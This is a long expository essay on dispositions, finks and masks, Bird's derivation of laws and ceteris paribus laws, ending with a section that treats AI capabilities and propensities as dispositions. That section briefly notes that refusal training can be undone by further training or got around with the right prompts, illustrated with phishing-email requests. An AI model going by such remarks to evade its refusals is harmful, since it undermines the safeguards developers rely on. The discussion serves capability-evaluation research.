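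She also asks what makes a proportion "suitable". A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred, counts as disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on only about a third of evenings. And if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, a fragile glass may break in less than 1 per cent of situations, because in most of them it is standing safely in a cupboard. If the suitable proportion can fall almost anywhere between "at least one" and "all", we learn very little from it about what dispositions have in common. The idea of proportions explains comparisons well, but not where to draw the line between having a disposition and lacking it.

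### Dispositions without conditionals

Some dispositions have no particular stimulus condition. A loquacious person, for example, talks when happy or sad, alone or in company. Other dispositions, such as fragility, have too many triggers to capture in a single condition. A fall or a soprano's high note can break a glass, a touch can break old parchment, and a change of temperature can break a wooden chair.

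Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, takes this as a reason to leave the stimulus out of the account. On her view, a disposition is defined by its manifestation alone, and an object has the disposition if that manifestation is possible for it in the right way. Fragility is a disposition to break, and a fragile thing is one that can easily break. She finds support in ordinary language, where words such as "soluble" and "transmissible" name only the manifestation, and dictionaries explain them with phrases such as "capable of being" rather than conditionals.

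The word "easily" is needed because nearly everything can break, even a steel bridge. It also makes fragility a matter of degree on her account. Champagne glasses break more easily than tumblers, tumblers more easily than bricks, and bricks more easily than steel bridges. The context determines how easily a thing must break to count as fragile.

She thinks the problem of finks and masks arises on any account, because a disposition belongs to the object while what happens also depends on the surroundings. Her view isn't meant to solve it. A person can say "I packed the vase because it can easily break" and also "I packed the vase so well that it can't break". The speaker holds fixed only what the vase is like in the first remark, but also how it is packed in the second. Calling the vase fragile is like making the first remark.

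Vetter's view has more trouble with dispositions that do seem to have a stimulus, such as a disposition to sneeze near flowers. Someone with this disposition can avoid sneezing by avoiding flowers, but couldn't work this out from knowing only that they sneeze easily. Vetter acknowledges this difficulty and the related question of how knowing about a disposition guides action. It also isn't obvious how her view would apply to Cartwright's capacities, which have no single manifestation.

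Other philosophers use mathematical models of causation to analyse dispositions. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, holds that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and analyses dispositions in terms of networks of causes and probabilities. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations for causal relations to deal with masks, mimics and degrees.

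The lack of an agreed definition doesn't settle the dispute between Humeans and their opponents. Even if no conditional matches "fragile" exactly, fragility might still depend only on the structure of the glass and the laws of nature. But Humeans can no longer use the simple analysis to support this claim.

### What a disposition rests on

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that every disposition has a causal basis. Suppose someone knocks an object in a deterministic world, where the laws and circumstances determine whether it breaks. If it doesn't break, they argued, it isn't fragile. If it does, something about it must have combined with the knock to cause the breaking, and this is the causal basis.

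The packed glass is a counterexample to one step of the argument, since it is fragile but doesn't break when struck. Lewis noticed that the argument relied on the simple conditional analysis, but he thought the flaw was minor. Most fragile things do break when struck, and those breakings need causes.

Fundamental particles are a harder case. An electron has no parts, as far as physicists can tell, so its disposition to repel other electrons can't rest on an arrangement of parts. Some philosophers conclude that this disposition is bare, meaning that it has no separate basis. Neil Williams objects that it might rest on some other property of the whole electron. He adds that physicists would mention only dispositions either way, because they learn about particles by bombarding them and seeing how they react.

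Fragile things can differ in their causal basis, the property that makes them break easily. Some are fragile because their atoms are irregularly arranged and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson concluded that fragility can't be identical with either property. They took it to be the further property of having some basis or other. If so, a glass's fragility seems to contribute nothing to its breaking, because the basis is what causes it to break.

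This may be less damaging than it sounds. In Molière's play, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This explains almost nothing about how opium works, but it does rule out that the patients fell asleep by coincidence or because something else in the medicine made them drowsy. To learn how opium causes sleep, we have to find the causal basis of the disposition.

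### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

Lewis required the causal basis of a disposition to be intrinsic to the thing that has it, and he used an example to show why. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because his very big, non-pacifist brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. The disposition responsible for this is the brother's. If having such a brother could serve as a causal basis, the disposition would wrongly count as Willie's own.

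McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that two exact duplicates under the same laws could differ in whether they have them. A city's vulnerability, for instance, depends on the defences outside its borders and on where its enemies are. A key can lose its power to open a certain front door when the owner changes the lock. Some philosophers answer that the key only had the power to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. This answer works for the key, but a similar replacement for the city's vulnerability is hard to find.

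Lewis's version of the electro-fink seems to involve an extrinsic disposition as well. A wire can deliver a lethal current only while a power supply feeds it, so the full causal basis isn't in the wire. Under his definition, the wire would therefore lack this disposition even with no fink attached.

If some dispositions are extrinsic, Lewis can't use the general principle that duplicates always have the same dispositions. Choi thinks this undermines Lewis's sorcerer example. But Lewis needs only the narrower claim that fragility is intrinsic, and few people would say that a glass stops being fragile because of what a sorcerer intends to do.

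A fink might also be inside the object. Choi describes an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass and an internal property that would destroy this microstructure if anyone struck the object. He thinks the object isn't fragile, since its own make-up prevents it from breaking. Lewis's definition implies that it is disposed both to break, because of its microstructure, and not to break, because of the property that would destroy that microstructure. Neither answer is clearly wrong. Someone who wants to predict the effect of a blow will side with Choi, but someone who worries that the protective property might fail has reason to keep track of both dispositions.

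### What observation can show

A single manifestation doesn't prove that a thing has a disposition. The styrofoam dish ends up in pieces without being fragile, and the wire on the electro-fink conducts when someone touches it, although it was dead a moment before. The concrete block breaks if it lands on its weak corner. Nothing outside the block interferes in that case, but an observer who inferred that the block was fragile would be generalising from a very unusual fall.

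The absence of a manifestation doesn't disprove a disposition. The stimulus condition may never have occurred, or a mask or fink may have prevented the manifestation. Saul Kripke imagined a shade called "killer yellow" that instantly kills anyone who looks at it. Things of that colour might be disposed to look yellow even though nobody could survive to see it.

When a disposition manifests only a certain proportion of the time, its manifestation may also be missing by chance. Suppose Fred becomes violent on one evening in three, independently of what happens on other evenings. The probability of five peaceful evenings in a row is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, so a visitor who stayed for five days might easily think him harmless. Ten peaceful evenings would have a probability of only 1.7 per cent and would be fairly good evidence against the disposition. But this assumes that nothing masked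 the disposition. If Fred's sister was staying with him and always calmed him down, we would learn little from the ten evenings about what he is like without her.

Rather than wait, observers can take the glass out of its packing, disconnect the machine from the wire or send the Hater of Styrofoam away, and then apply the stimulus again. They can also strike other glasses from the same production line. If fragility is intrinsic and the glasses are alike in the relevant ways, the broken ones are evidence about the unbroken one, even if a sorcerer is guarding it. But if each glass contained a fink of the kind Choi describes, every duplicate would survive the blow, and only examining the glass itself could reveal the structure that would otherwise have made it break. If the disposition is extrinsic, the surroundings have to match too. An exact copy of a city could stand for centuries in a place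 where it had no enemies, and that would not show that the original was safe.

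## From dispositions to laws, and laws with exceptions

A disposition belongs to a particular thing, such as a glass, while a law covers everything of a certain kind. Anyone who thinks that laws hold because of dispositions has to explain how dispositions lead to laws. Bird does this with a short derivation that starts from dispositional essentialism, the view that at least some basic properties are dispositions by nature, so that nothing could have the property without the disposition. One of his examples is inertial mass, which he takes to be a disposition to accelerate in a certain way when a force acts.

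### Bird's derivation

Let P be a property, S a stimulus condition and M a manifestation. The argument runs as follows, slightly simplified from Cartwright and Merlussi's layout.

1. Necessarily, whatever has P is disposed to do M in S.
2. Necessarily, whatever is disposed to do M in S would do M if S occurred.
3. So, necessarily, whatever has P would do M if S occurred.
4. Suppose that some thing x has P, and that S occurs to it.
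5. Then x does M.
6. Since x could be anything, everything that has P and meets S does M. In symbols, ∀x((Px ∧ Sx) ⊃ Mx).

The first line is dispositional essentialism, and the second comes from the simple conditional analysis. To illustrate the rest, let P be having a mass of 2 kilograms, S a total force of 10 newtons, and M an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. By line 3, any 2-kilogram body would accelerate at that rate if that force acted on it, even if no force ever does. If the force does act on such a body, the body must accelerate at that rate, because otherwise line 3 would be false of it. The argument depends only on the body's mass, so the conclusion holds for all bodies of that mass.

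The conclusion is a universal regularity, as a regularity theorist would want, but it holds because of what mass is. Bird can also distinguish laws from accidents, because on his view a regularity is a law if and only if it follows from the nature of one or more dispositional properties. The limit on the size of uranium spheres follows from uranium's dispositions, whereas gold's dispositions set no limit on the size of gold spheres. He doesn't need Armstrong's relation of necessitation between universals, so he doesn't have to explain what that relation is.

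The derivation deals with one mass and one force at a time, but Newton's second law covers every mass and force with a single formula. A dispositional essentialist can repeat the argument for each combination, but would still have to explain why all the results fit the formula. Hildebrand mentions that critics think the view struggles to explain mathematical laws like this one, among others.

### Where the exceptions come in

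The argument fails at line 2 because of finks and masks. Arsenic is disposed to make people ill when they swallow it, but someone who has taken an antidote may swallow arsenic and stay well. Line 3 is then false of arsenic, and the universal law doesn't follow.

Bird replaces line 2 with a weaker claim, that whatever is disposed to do M in S would do M if S occurred and no finks or masks were present. (He calls masks "antidotes", even when they have nothing to do with poison.) The remaining steps then lead to a weaker law:

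Everything that has P and meets S does M, so long as no fink or mask is present.

This is a ceteris paribus law, of which Bird distinguishes two kinds. A comparative one requires other factors to stay constant, as when the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. An exclusive one requires disturbing factors to be absent, and this is the kind his argument produces. For example, the law that arsenic makes people ill holds only in the absence of antidotes that protect the body or immunity acquired by gradual exposure. Both of these are masks, because they leave the arsenic itself unchanged. An antidote that reacts with the arsenic and makes it harmless is a fink.

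Bird counts this result in favour of his view. If the simple conditional analysis had been true, his view would have implied that no law has exceptions, and the many laws that do would have been evidence against it. But the result helps him only if we can recognise a fink or mask without waiting to see whether M happens. Toxicologists can do this for arsenic, because they can find out whether a patient has taken an antidote before they know whether the patient will fall ill. If a mask were just anything that keeps arsenic from making someone ill, the law that arsenic makes people ill would be trivial, because anyone who took arsenic and stayed well would count as a masked case.

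In 2005 Bird left open whether any dispositions are free of both finks and masks. Cartwright and Merlussi report that he argued in a 2007 book that fundamental dispositions have no finks and are very unlikely to have masks. His claim about finks is plausible. A fink such as a device that heats a brittle object when someone strikes it removes the brittleness by changing the object's structure, but an electron's charge, as far as physicists know, doesn't depend on any structure.

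Bird's claim about masks depends on what counts as a disposition's manifestation. If two charged spheres are disposed to move apart, gravity masks that disposition when it balances the electric force between them. But if charge is a disposition to exert a force, and component forces are real, gravity masks nothing, because the full electric force is still there. On that view, Bird's claim is reasonable for charge, but this doesn't show that it holds for every fundamental property. Showing that masks are "very unlikely" wouldn't be enough either, since one exception makes a universal law false. Cartwright and Merlussi add that even strict fundamental laws would cover everything that happens only if all of it depends on fundamental dispositions, which Bird's account of laws doesn't imply.

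### Could the laws have been different?

If the first two lines are necessary, so is the conclusion, and no possible world could contain mass without the laws that come with it. Most people think the laws could have been different, and many philosophers reject Bird's view for this reason.

Bird answers that the laws only seem contingent. We have to discover them by observation, but that doesn't show that they could have been different. Saul Kripke argued that water is necessarily H₂O, although chemists had to find this out. Bird's own example is the law that salt dissolves in water. Salt consists of charged particles held together by the electrical attraction that Coulomb's law describes, so salt can exist only where Coulomb's law is true. He argues that Coulomb's law is also enough to ensure that water dissolves salt, so salt dissolves in water in every world that contains salt, even if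 Coulomb's law is false in other worlds.

The example shows that a law can be necessary without seeming so. Dispositional essentialists believe that Coulomb's law itself is necessary, but the example doesn't show this. A critic could also ask whether some slightly different law might hold salt together without letting water dissolve it.

The constants of physics are a harder case. The gravitational constant G is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, and it seems that bodies could have had mass even if G had been 6.68 × 10⁻¹¹. Bird compares G with the exponent in the law that the brightness of light falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance from a lamp, the light spreads over four times the area, so its brightness falls to a quarter. The exponent has to be exactly 2 if energy is conserved. If it were 2.000001, less light would cross a large sphere around the lamp than a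 small one, even in empty space, and energy would have vanished on the way. But someone who had only measured the brightness might think that the exponent could have been 2.000001.

Physicists may one day find that something similar fixes the value of G, but for now this is only a hope. Bird cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, who speculated that there might be no fundamental constants at all. A dispositional essentialist could instead say that bodies in a world with a different G would have a property much like mass, but not mass itself. That answer is consistent, but it can be given to any example of a different law, so such examples cannot test the view.

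### Laws about totals

When two charged bodies interact, their total charge stays the same. Each body may be disposed to attract or repel the other, but the law of charge conservation is about the total, and it's hard to see which thing's disposition it could describe. The same problem arises for the conservation of energy and momentum, and for symmetry laws.

A dispositional essentialist can partly explain why momentum is conserved by appealing to how objects are disposed to push each other. When two billiard balls collide, each pushes the other equally hard in the opposite direction, so one gains exactly the momentum that the other loses. But momentum is conserved in every kind of interaction, and if the various forces come from separate dispositions, the essentialist still has to explain why all of them conserve it.

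Bird considers a proposal based on work by John Bigelow, Brian Ellis and Caroline Lierse, who suggested in 1992 that the world as a whole belongs to a kind and has its own essence. The world might then be disposed to conserve energy in response to any event. This identifies something that has the disposition, but every event would trigger it and apparently nothing could mask it, so it is hard to say how it differs from a plain law that energy is conserved. Bird calls the conservation laws an important challenge.

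Bird has a better answer to Joel Katzav's 2004 objection about the principle of least action. Physicists using this principle calculate a quantity called the action for each path a system might take between two states. In simple cases, the system takes the path with the smallest action. Katzav objected that this method assumes that several paths are possible, whereas on Bird's view a system's dispositions leave only one. Bird replies that the method requires only that the other paths can be described without contradiction, not that the system could really have taken them.

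Bird admits that he has no clear answer to a problem about mass in classical physics. A body's inertial mass determines how much it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly it attracts other bodies. The two are always proportional, which is why a hammer and a feather fall at the same rate on the Moon. If they are two properties, their proportionality is a further law that follows from neither. If they are one property, it has two different manifestations, and Bird thinks no fundamental property can have more than one. Cartwright puts no such limit on capacities, so this problem doesn't arise for her. Bird hopes that general relativity will help, because it treats mass as a disposition to curve space and time, but he leaves the matter to future physics.

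### Are powers empty explanations?

Saying that electrons repel each other because they have the power to do so seems to explain no more than Molière's doctor did when he said that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Hildebrand states the general requirement behind this complaint, that an explanation of the regularities in nature must not replace the original question with another that is just as difficult. He imagines a poker dealer who deals himself a royal flush, the best possible hand. A demon who wanted you to lose might have arranged the cards, but then we would have to ask why such a demon exists.

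Hildebrand thinks some theories of powers can meet the requirement. Suppose properties are universals, so that charge is the very same property in every electron, and suppose each property has its dispositions by nature. Things that share a property must then behave alike in the same conditions, whatever those dispositions are. This explains why there is a regularity at all, but not why electrons repel each other instead of attracting. If charge is fundamental, that may have no explanation.

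In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) raise David Hume's objection to the idea that powers justify predictions. Even if bread nourished us yesterday because of a secret power, we would still need to know that today's bread has the same power. On Bird's view, nothing can have a charge without the power that goes with it, but we would still need observational evidence that the next particle has a charge. Powers may therefore help explain why nature is regular without making it any easier to justify expecting it to stay regular.

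### Do powers leave any work for laws?

If a body's mass by itself determines how it responds to a force, the law F = ma plays no part in making it move. Stephen Mumford therefore argued in *Laws in Nature* (2004) that a view like Bird's eliminates laws instead of explaining them. Physicists could still use the equation, but they would be using it to describe properties, and nothing in the world would be a law in the sense philosophers have given the word. Bird keeps the word for regularities that follow from dispositions. Hildebrand points out that the two sides need not disagree about what exists.

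In 2017, Heather Demarest and Samuel Kimpton-Nye each combined powers with Lewis's best system account. According to Hildebrand, they keep Lewis's definition of a law but allow the facts that the best system summarises to include dispositions. This improves on Bird's derivation because a short axiom such as "total charge never changes" could belong to the best summary by being simple and informative, even if it describes no single thing's disposition. The combined account also doesn't need the summary to make events happen, because the powers do that.

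The objection that Lewis's standards are a matter of human taste also applies to Demarest and Kimpton-Nye, but it is less serious for them. If the standards changed, different statements would count as laws, but each thing would have the same powers and behave the same way. They give up Bird's direct link between a property and its law. They still need to explain why total charge never changes, since including the fact in a summary doesn't explain it.

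### False or trivial

Even if Mumford dropped the word "law", economists and doctors would still rely on generalisations that have exceptions. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss the claim that the price of a product rises when demand for it rises and supply stays the same. As stated, this is almost certainly false, because sellers may not know that demand has risen, buyers may behave irrationally on a large scale, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. Adding each exception to the law as a condition doesn't help, because there seems to be no end to the list. Adding "unless something interferes" instead makes the law trivially true if "something interferes" only means that the price failed to rise.

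Marc Lange presented this dilemma in 1993. It matters because much of science seems to depend on such generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives as examples that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that people try to do what they believe will get them what they want. If explanation requires laws, and these generalisations are not laws, then biology, economics and psychology explain very little. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, and the rest have to show either that science can explain without laws or that a law can have exceptions without being trivial.

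Lange (2002) thinks an open-ended clause can have a definite meaning. One example is the claim that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, had committed fraud, had shown exceptional gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". We know roughly what would count as another exception of the same sort. The claim would be false if the navy had regularly commissioned competent shopkeepers. Scientists may likewise share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance without being able to list every case.

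Earman and Roberts reply that astrologers could say the same. If someone's personality doesn't fit the time of birth, an astrologer can claim that only experts know when the connection holds. Lange answers that scientists, unlike astrologers, agree on how to test a claim. But a whole community could agree on this and still change its idea of interference, without noticing, whenever new results required it. Earman and Roberts see no way to rule this out unless people can state what a law implies before they test it. This demand is fair, but people can meet it for a particular test without listing everything that might interfere.

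### Strict laws in physics

Many philosophers have defended ceteris paribus laws by arguing that even physics has them. Earman and colleagues reply that the laws of fundamental physics, as physicists state them, contain no ceteris paribus clause. They hold that today's laws, if true, are true without exception, but they don't claim that the laws are true.

One supposed example is the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature. Lange argued that the law's conditions could never be listed in full, because someone might hammer on the end of the bar, encase it in something rigid, and so on. Earman and colleagues answer that the list seems endless only to someone who avoids the vocabulary of physics, since physicists can simply require that no external stress acts on the bar's surface.

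Carl Hempel had made a similar point about the planets in 1988. To predict an orbit from Newton's theory, an astronomer has to assume that there is no friction, magnetism or radiation pressure, and even that no angels or devils are pushing the planets. It is enough to assume that the total force on each body equals the gravitational force from the others. This assumption is a condition for applying the theory to a particular case, not a condition on the law of gravitation itself.

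Earman and colleagues use the same distinction against Cartwright's early argument. If a physicist gets a body's motion wrong by leaving out electric charge, the mistake is in the description of the case, not in the law of gravitation. Smith (2002), in *Violated laws, ceteris paribus clauses, and capacities*, likewise concludes that the law isn't even apparently violated in the example that started the debate. This answer, like Spurrett's, depends on component forces being real. Earman and colleagues argue that they are, because successful theories refer to them and people can measure some of them. When you stand still on a bathroom scale, the total force on you is about zero, but the scale shows your weight.

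This doesn't help economics or psychology. Earman and Roberts explain that those sciences can't do what physics does because their exceptions come from outside the subject, and their vocabulary isn't rich enough to describe them. For example, a stroke may keep a person who wants a drink from reaching for one. Psychologists can't exclude strokes, and all the other physical events that might have the same effect, in terms of beliefs and desires alone.

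Earman and colleagues conclude that there are no ceteris paribus laws in these sciences either, mainly because nobody could test one. Suppose a psychologist claims that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs. An F that isn't a G doesn't refute this, because something may have interfered. To make a prediction, the psychologist has to assume that nothing interferes. If there is a way to state and check this assumption, it can replace "other things being equal", and the law becomes strict. Otherwise, the prediction depends on an untestable assumption.

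On their view, "other things being equal, smoking causes cancer" is shorthand for a body of precise findings, such as that lung cancer is more common among smokers and that compounds in tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate. Once a doctor has stated these findings, the law adds nothing. In *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, Glymour takes their objections seriously but answers that at least some ceteris paribus claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit". Roughly, this means that an investigator who keeps collecting evidence will eventually settle on the right answer, though perhaps without ever knowing that they have done so.

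### An explanation for every exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a way out of the dilemma in 1995. They argued that a ceteris paribus law is not trivial if every exception has an independent explanation, rather than one invented to save the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a law as containing a promise. Someone who asserts it undertakes to identify what interfered each time the expected result fails to occur.

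John Canfield and Keith Lehrer published an example in 1961 that shows how this works. A thread breaks if it carries a weight greater than its strength. Suppose an iron weight of 12 newtons hangs from a thread that can support only 10, but the thread doesn't break. A magnet above the weight is pulling it up with a force of 3 newtons, so the thread carries only 9. The magnet also explains other things, such as why a nearby compass needle has moved. Pietroski and Rey require an interfering factor to explain something else in this way, so that people can't invent one merely to save the law. *Other Things Being Equal* similarly requires that apparent exceptions be due to real interfering factors.

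Earman and Roberts found a serious gap in the proposal. It allows the absurd law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conductivity. A rubber ball is an exception, but the molecular structure of rubber explains why it doesn't conduct, as well as other facts about the ball, such as how it responds to heat. The same is true of glass marbles and wooden beads, so every exception has an independent explanation.

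Earman and colleagues give a similar example, the supposed law that white substances are safe to eat. Many are, and chemists can explain why each of the others is poisonous. In both cases, the two halves of the supposed law are unconnected. The load on a thread contributes to its breaking, even when a magnet supports part of the load, but a ball's shape doesn't contribute to its conductivity. Earman and Roberts doubt that Pietroski and Rey could add a requirement of relevance without relying on the notion of a law that they were trying to explain. But an experimenter can often check for relevance without defining it, for example by comparing how a copper ball and a copper cube conduct.

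### Laws about what things are disposed to do

A dispositional reading supplies the missing connection. It takes the law about threads to mean that a load disposes a thread to break, and the law about prices to mean that rising demand disposes a price to rise. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, thinks most laws are ceteris paribus laws because the world is messy, but that some also reveal a simplicity beneath the mess. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, uses dispositions to state when such a law is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his approach with Bird's, in which the law is about behaviour and keeps its ceteris paribus clause. Hüttemann takes the law to be about the disposition itself, which is present whether or not anything interferes, so the clause is unnecessary.

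This avoids the first half of the dilemma, because an overloaded thread that doesn't break is no longer a counterexample. *Can Capacities rescue us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?* explains that philosophers find the move attractive because a thing has its disposition whether or not other things are equal, so nobody has to know whether they are equal on a given occasion. But some laws need an "other things being equal" clause even when we read them as laws about capacities. For example, "Sparrows can fly" ascribes a capacity, but a sparrow with a badly broken wing has lost it.

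The second half of the dilemma also returns as a question about evidence, which Earman and Roberts raise against Cartwright. She believes that real situations often contain influences that no theory covers. If so, they argue, any course of events would be compatible with any set of claims about capacities, because someone who believes the claims could always attribute an unexpected result to such an influence.

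Hüttemann answers that physicists have methods for dealing with disturbing factors, so they can test the law without listing everything that might interfere. A falling table-tennis ball illustrates one such method. Near the ground, a body in free fall should accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 3 metres a second, the ball's acceleration falls about 12 per cent short of this. If air resistance is responsible, removing half the air from the chamber should cut the shortfall to about 6 per cent, and removing half of what remains should cut it to about 3 per cent. An experimenter who found this pattern would have good evidence of how the ball is disposed to fall without air, even if no pump could produce a perfect vacuum.

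Earman and Roberts considered a similar suggestion from Harold Kincaid, who thought that a law gains support if it becomes more accurate as conditions approach the ideal. They objected that this makes sense only if we know what the ideal conditions are, in which case we can write them into the law. They are right that we could do this for the ball. But the experimenter can learn what the ball is disposed to do by knowing about only one interfering factor, the air, even without knowing about others. Similarly, if an economist finds that prices respond more closely to demand as sellers become better informed, the result supports a claim about what demand contributes, even though the economist couldn't list everything else that might affect a price.

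### When interference explains an exception

These arguments suggest four checks when someone blames an exception on interference. There should be evidence of the interfering factor apart from the exception. The factor should account for the size and direction of the departure, so that changing it changes the result. The condition named in the law should make a difference to the outcome, as load does for threads but shape doesn't for conductivity. People should decide what counts as interference before they see the result, or at least be willing to apply the same standard to results that support their view.

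| Claim | Exception | Alleged interference | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thread breaks if its load exceeds its strength | A thread survives a weight of 12 newtons | A magnet supports part of the weight | The compass shows the magnet, and the thread breaks without it |
| Planets move as Newton's theory predicts | Mercury strays from its path | An unseen planet, Vulcan | Astronomers never found the planet |
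| Spherical bodies conduct electricity | A rubber ball doesn't conduct | The structure of rubber | The structure is real, but shape is irrelevant |
| Time of birth determines personality | A person doesn't fit the prediction | Influences that only an astrologer can judge | The astrologer names them afterwards |

The appeal to interference explains the exception only in the case of the magnet, and in the other three cases it protects a false claim. Vulcan differs from the astrologer's influences because the astronomers who proposed it made a prediction that others could check. Looking for the planet was reasonable, especially after the success with Neptune, but relying on it became unreasonable once the searches had failed.

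A disposition may be present even if it doesn't manifest and we find no interference, because the manifestation may be missing by chance, as on Fred's peaceful evenings. A radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a day, and if it doesn't decay, physicists don't conclude that something stopped it. Under Pietroski and Rey's requirement, they would have to look for an interfering factor that isn't there. Similarly, many lifelong smokers never get lung cancer. Some may have had protective genes and others may have been lucky, so the evidence on smoking doesn't support the claim that something must have protected every one of them.

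## AI capabilities and propensities as dispositions

A language model that gives the wrong answer to a sum may be unable to add, or it may be able to add but have done something else this time, such as following an earlier instruction to answer every question with a joke. In the second case, something interfered with the model's ability, just as a toxicologist would say that something interfered with the arsenic if a patient swallowed it and stayed well. To choose between the two explanations, we need to know what it means for a model to be able to add.

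Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an answer from philosophers' work on human abilities. They start from the view, which they think most people in machine learning hold, that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some conditions. Reliable success under some conditions is enough because a model's success depends heavily on how the tester words the question. Asking it to reason step by step, for example, often raises its scores but presumably doesn't give it a new ability.

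They argue that this definition is too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. Similarly, in a real test, the early language model BERT scored well on deciding whether one sentence follows from others, largely because it followed a few rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which these rules gave the wrong answer, its scores fell. Both are cases of mimicry, like the styrofoam dish.

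### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition. Slightly simplified, it reads:

A model is able to do X if and only if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained as directed at X.

They call this directedness "trying", without claiming that a model has a will. (Whether models have real intentions is a separate debate. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach it by looking at models' internal representations as well as their dispositions to act.)

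One way to test whether a model is trying to add is to change the input. Its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. The model told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might also produce 57, but it would probably fail the second part, because its answer would be likely to change with the wording. A model can also be trying to add without succeeding, as when its total is always one too low however the user words the question.

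The test works less well for translation, where almost any change to the wording changes the task. It also can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model to find out what an output is directed at.

Suppose a model receives 200 requests to write a phishing email, a message meant to trick people into giving away passwords. It refuses 180 and attempts 20, and 18 of those emails are convincing. The model has succeeded on 9 per cent of the requests but on 90 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin would set aside the refusals and judge the capability by the 20 attempts. They also think it makes sense to report how often a model tries, which here is 10 per cent of the time.

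Developers often teach models to refuse certain requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of output people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this leaves most capabilities intact and mainly makes the model try to do what was requested less often. They point out that it changes a model only slightly compared with earlier training, that a little further training undoes it, and that people can get around it with the right prompts.

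### A model that never tries

Suppose this training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model could no longer produce it. Yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, in which case the definition implies that the model can. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem. Philosophers had already raised it for human abilities, since a person may be unable even to try. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the conditional is either true or false here, because their notion of trying is so thin.

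The definition gives a worse result if its "if" is read as in elementary logic. A model that never tries to do something never tries and fails, so it would count as able to do it, just as the anvil that nobody strikes would count as fragile. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a success rate when few attempts remain, but this is advice about evidence and doesn't settle whether a model that makes no attempts has the ability.

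They mention an amendment under which a model is able to do X if it would do X by trying some action available to it. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. The perfectly trained model would then lose its ability to produce hate speech, as most people would expect. But the amendment makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, and ability was defined in terms of trying to keep the two separate.

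As with Choi's glass, whether the model counts as having the ability can depend on the purpose of the question. Someone who only wants to predict what this model will do can say that it lacks the ability, but a developer who fears that later training might undo the refusals should keep track of what the model would do without them.

### Demands and incentives

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, and distinguishes them by which features of a situation affect the behaviour. A capability is a disposition whose probability of manifesting depends on the demands of the task. For carrying out a cyberattack, these might include how many weaknesses the attacker has to exploit in sequence. A propensity is a disposition whose probability of manifesting depends on the incentives. For harmful behaviour, these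 might include whether the request presents the harm as justified, or whether there are signs that someone is watching.

They write both capabilities and propensities as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. In the phishing example, a more suspicious target would be a demand and might lower the 90 per cent success rate. A user's claim to be running a security exercise would be an incentive and might raise the 10 per cent rate of attempts.

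The same feature of a situation can affect both a model's capability and its propensity. A longer task is harder, but it may also make a model more likely to give a short, evasive answer. Voudouris and colleagues allow that there may be other useful ways to divide up situations, such as by the time available or the ambiguity of the prompt.

Success often depends on both kinds of disposition, capabilities and propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which counts biases and personality-like traits as propensities, gives the example of a system that communicates well but is less likely to persuade people because it has little tendency to manipulate them.

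Voudouris and colleagues think any serious account of dispositions has three commitments. One is that every disposition has a causal basis, which consists of properties of the system that combine with properties of the situation to cause the behaviour. For arithmetic, the basis is the model's architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training, which combine with the problem to cause the answer. Testers need evidence that this happens, but they don't need to know how. They can get that evidence by holding the system fixed and varying the situation.

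The other two commitments are that dispositions come in degrees and that we can compare systems' dispositions even if nobody has tested the systems in the same situations. But one model may cope better with long numbers, and another with sums that take many steps. As with the tumbler and the plaster figure, which is better at arithmetic then depends on how much weight we give each kind of problem. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that testers could compare the models' whole patterns of response. This avoids choosing weights, but it doesn't always show that one model is better.

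### Traits as scores

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define traits such as truthfulness by behaviour and leave out its internal causes, partly to avoid describing models as if they were people. For them, a trait is a score computed from a set of inputs and the model's responses to them, such as the percentage of truthful answers.

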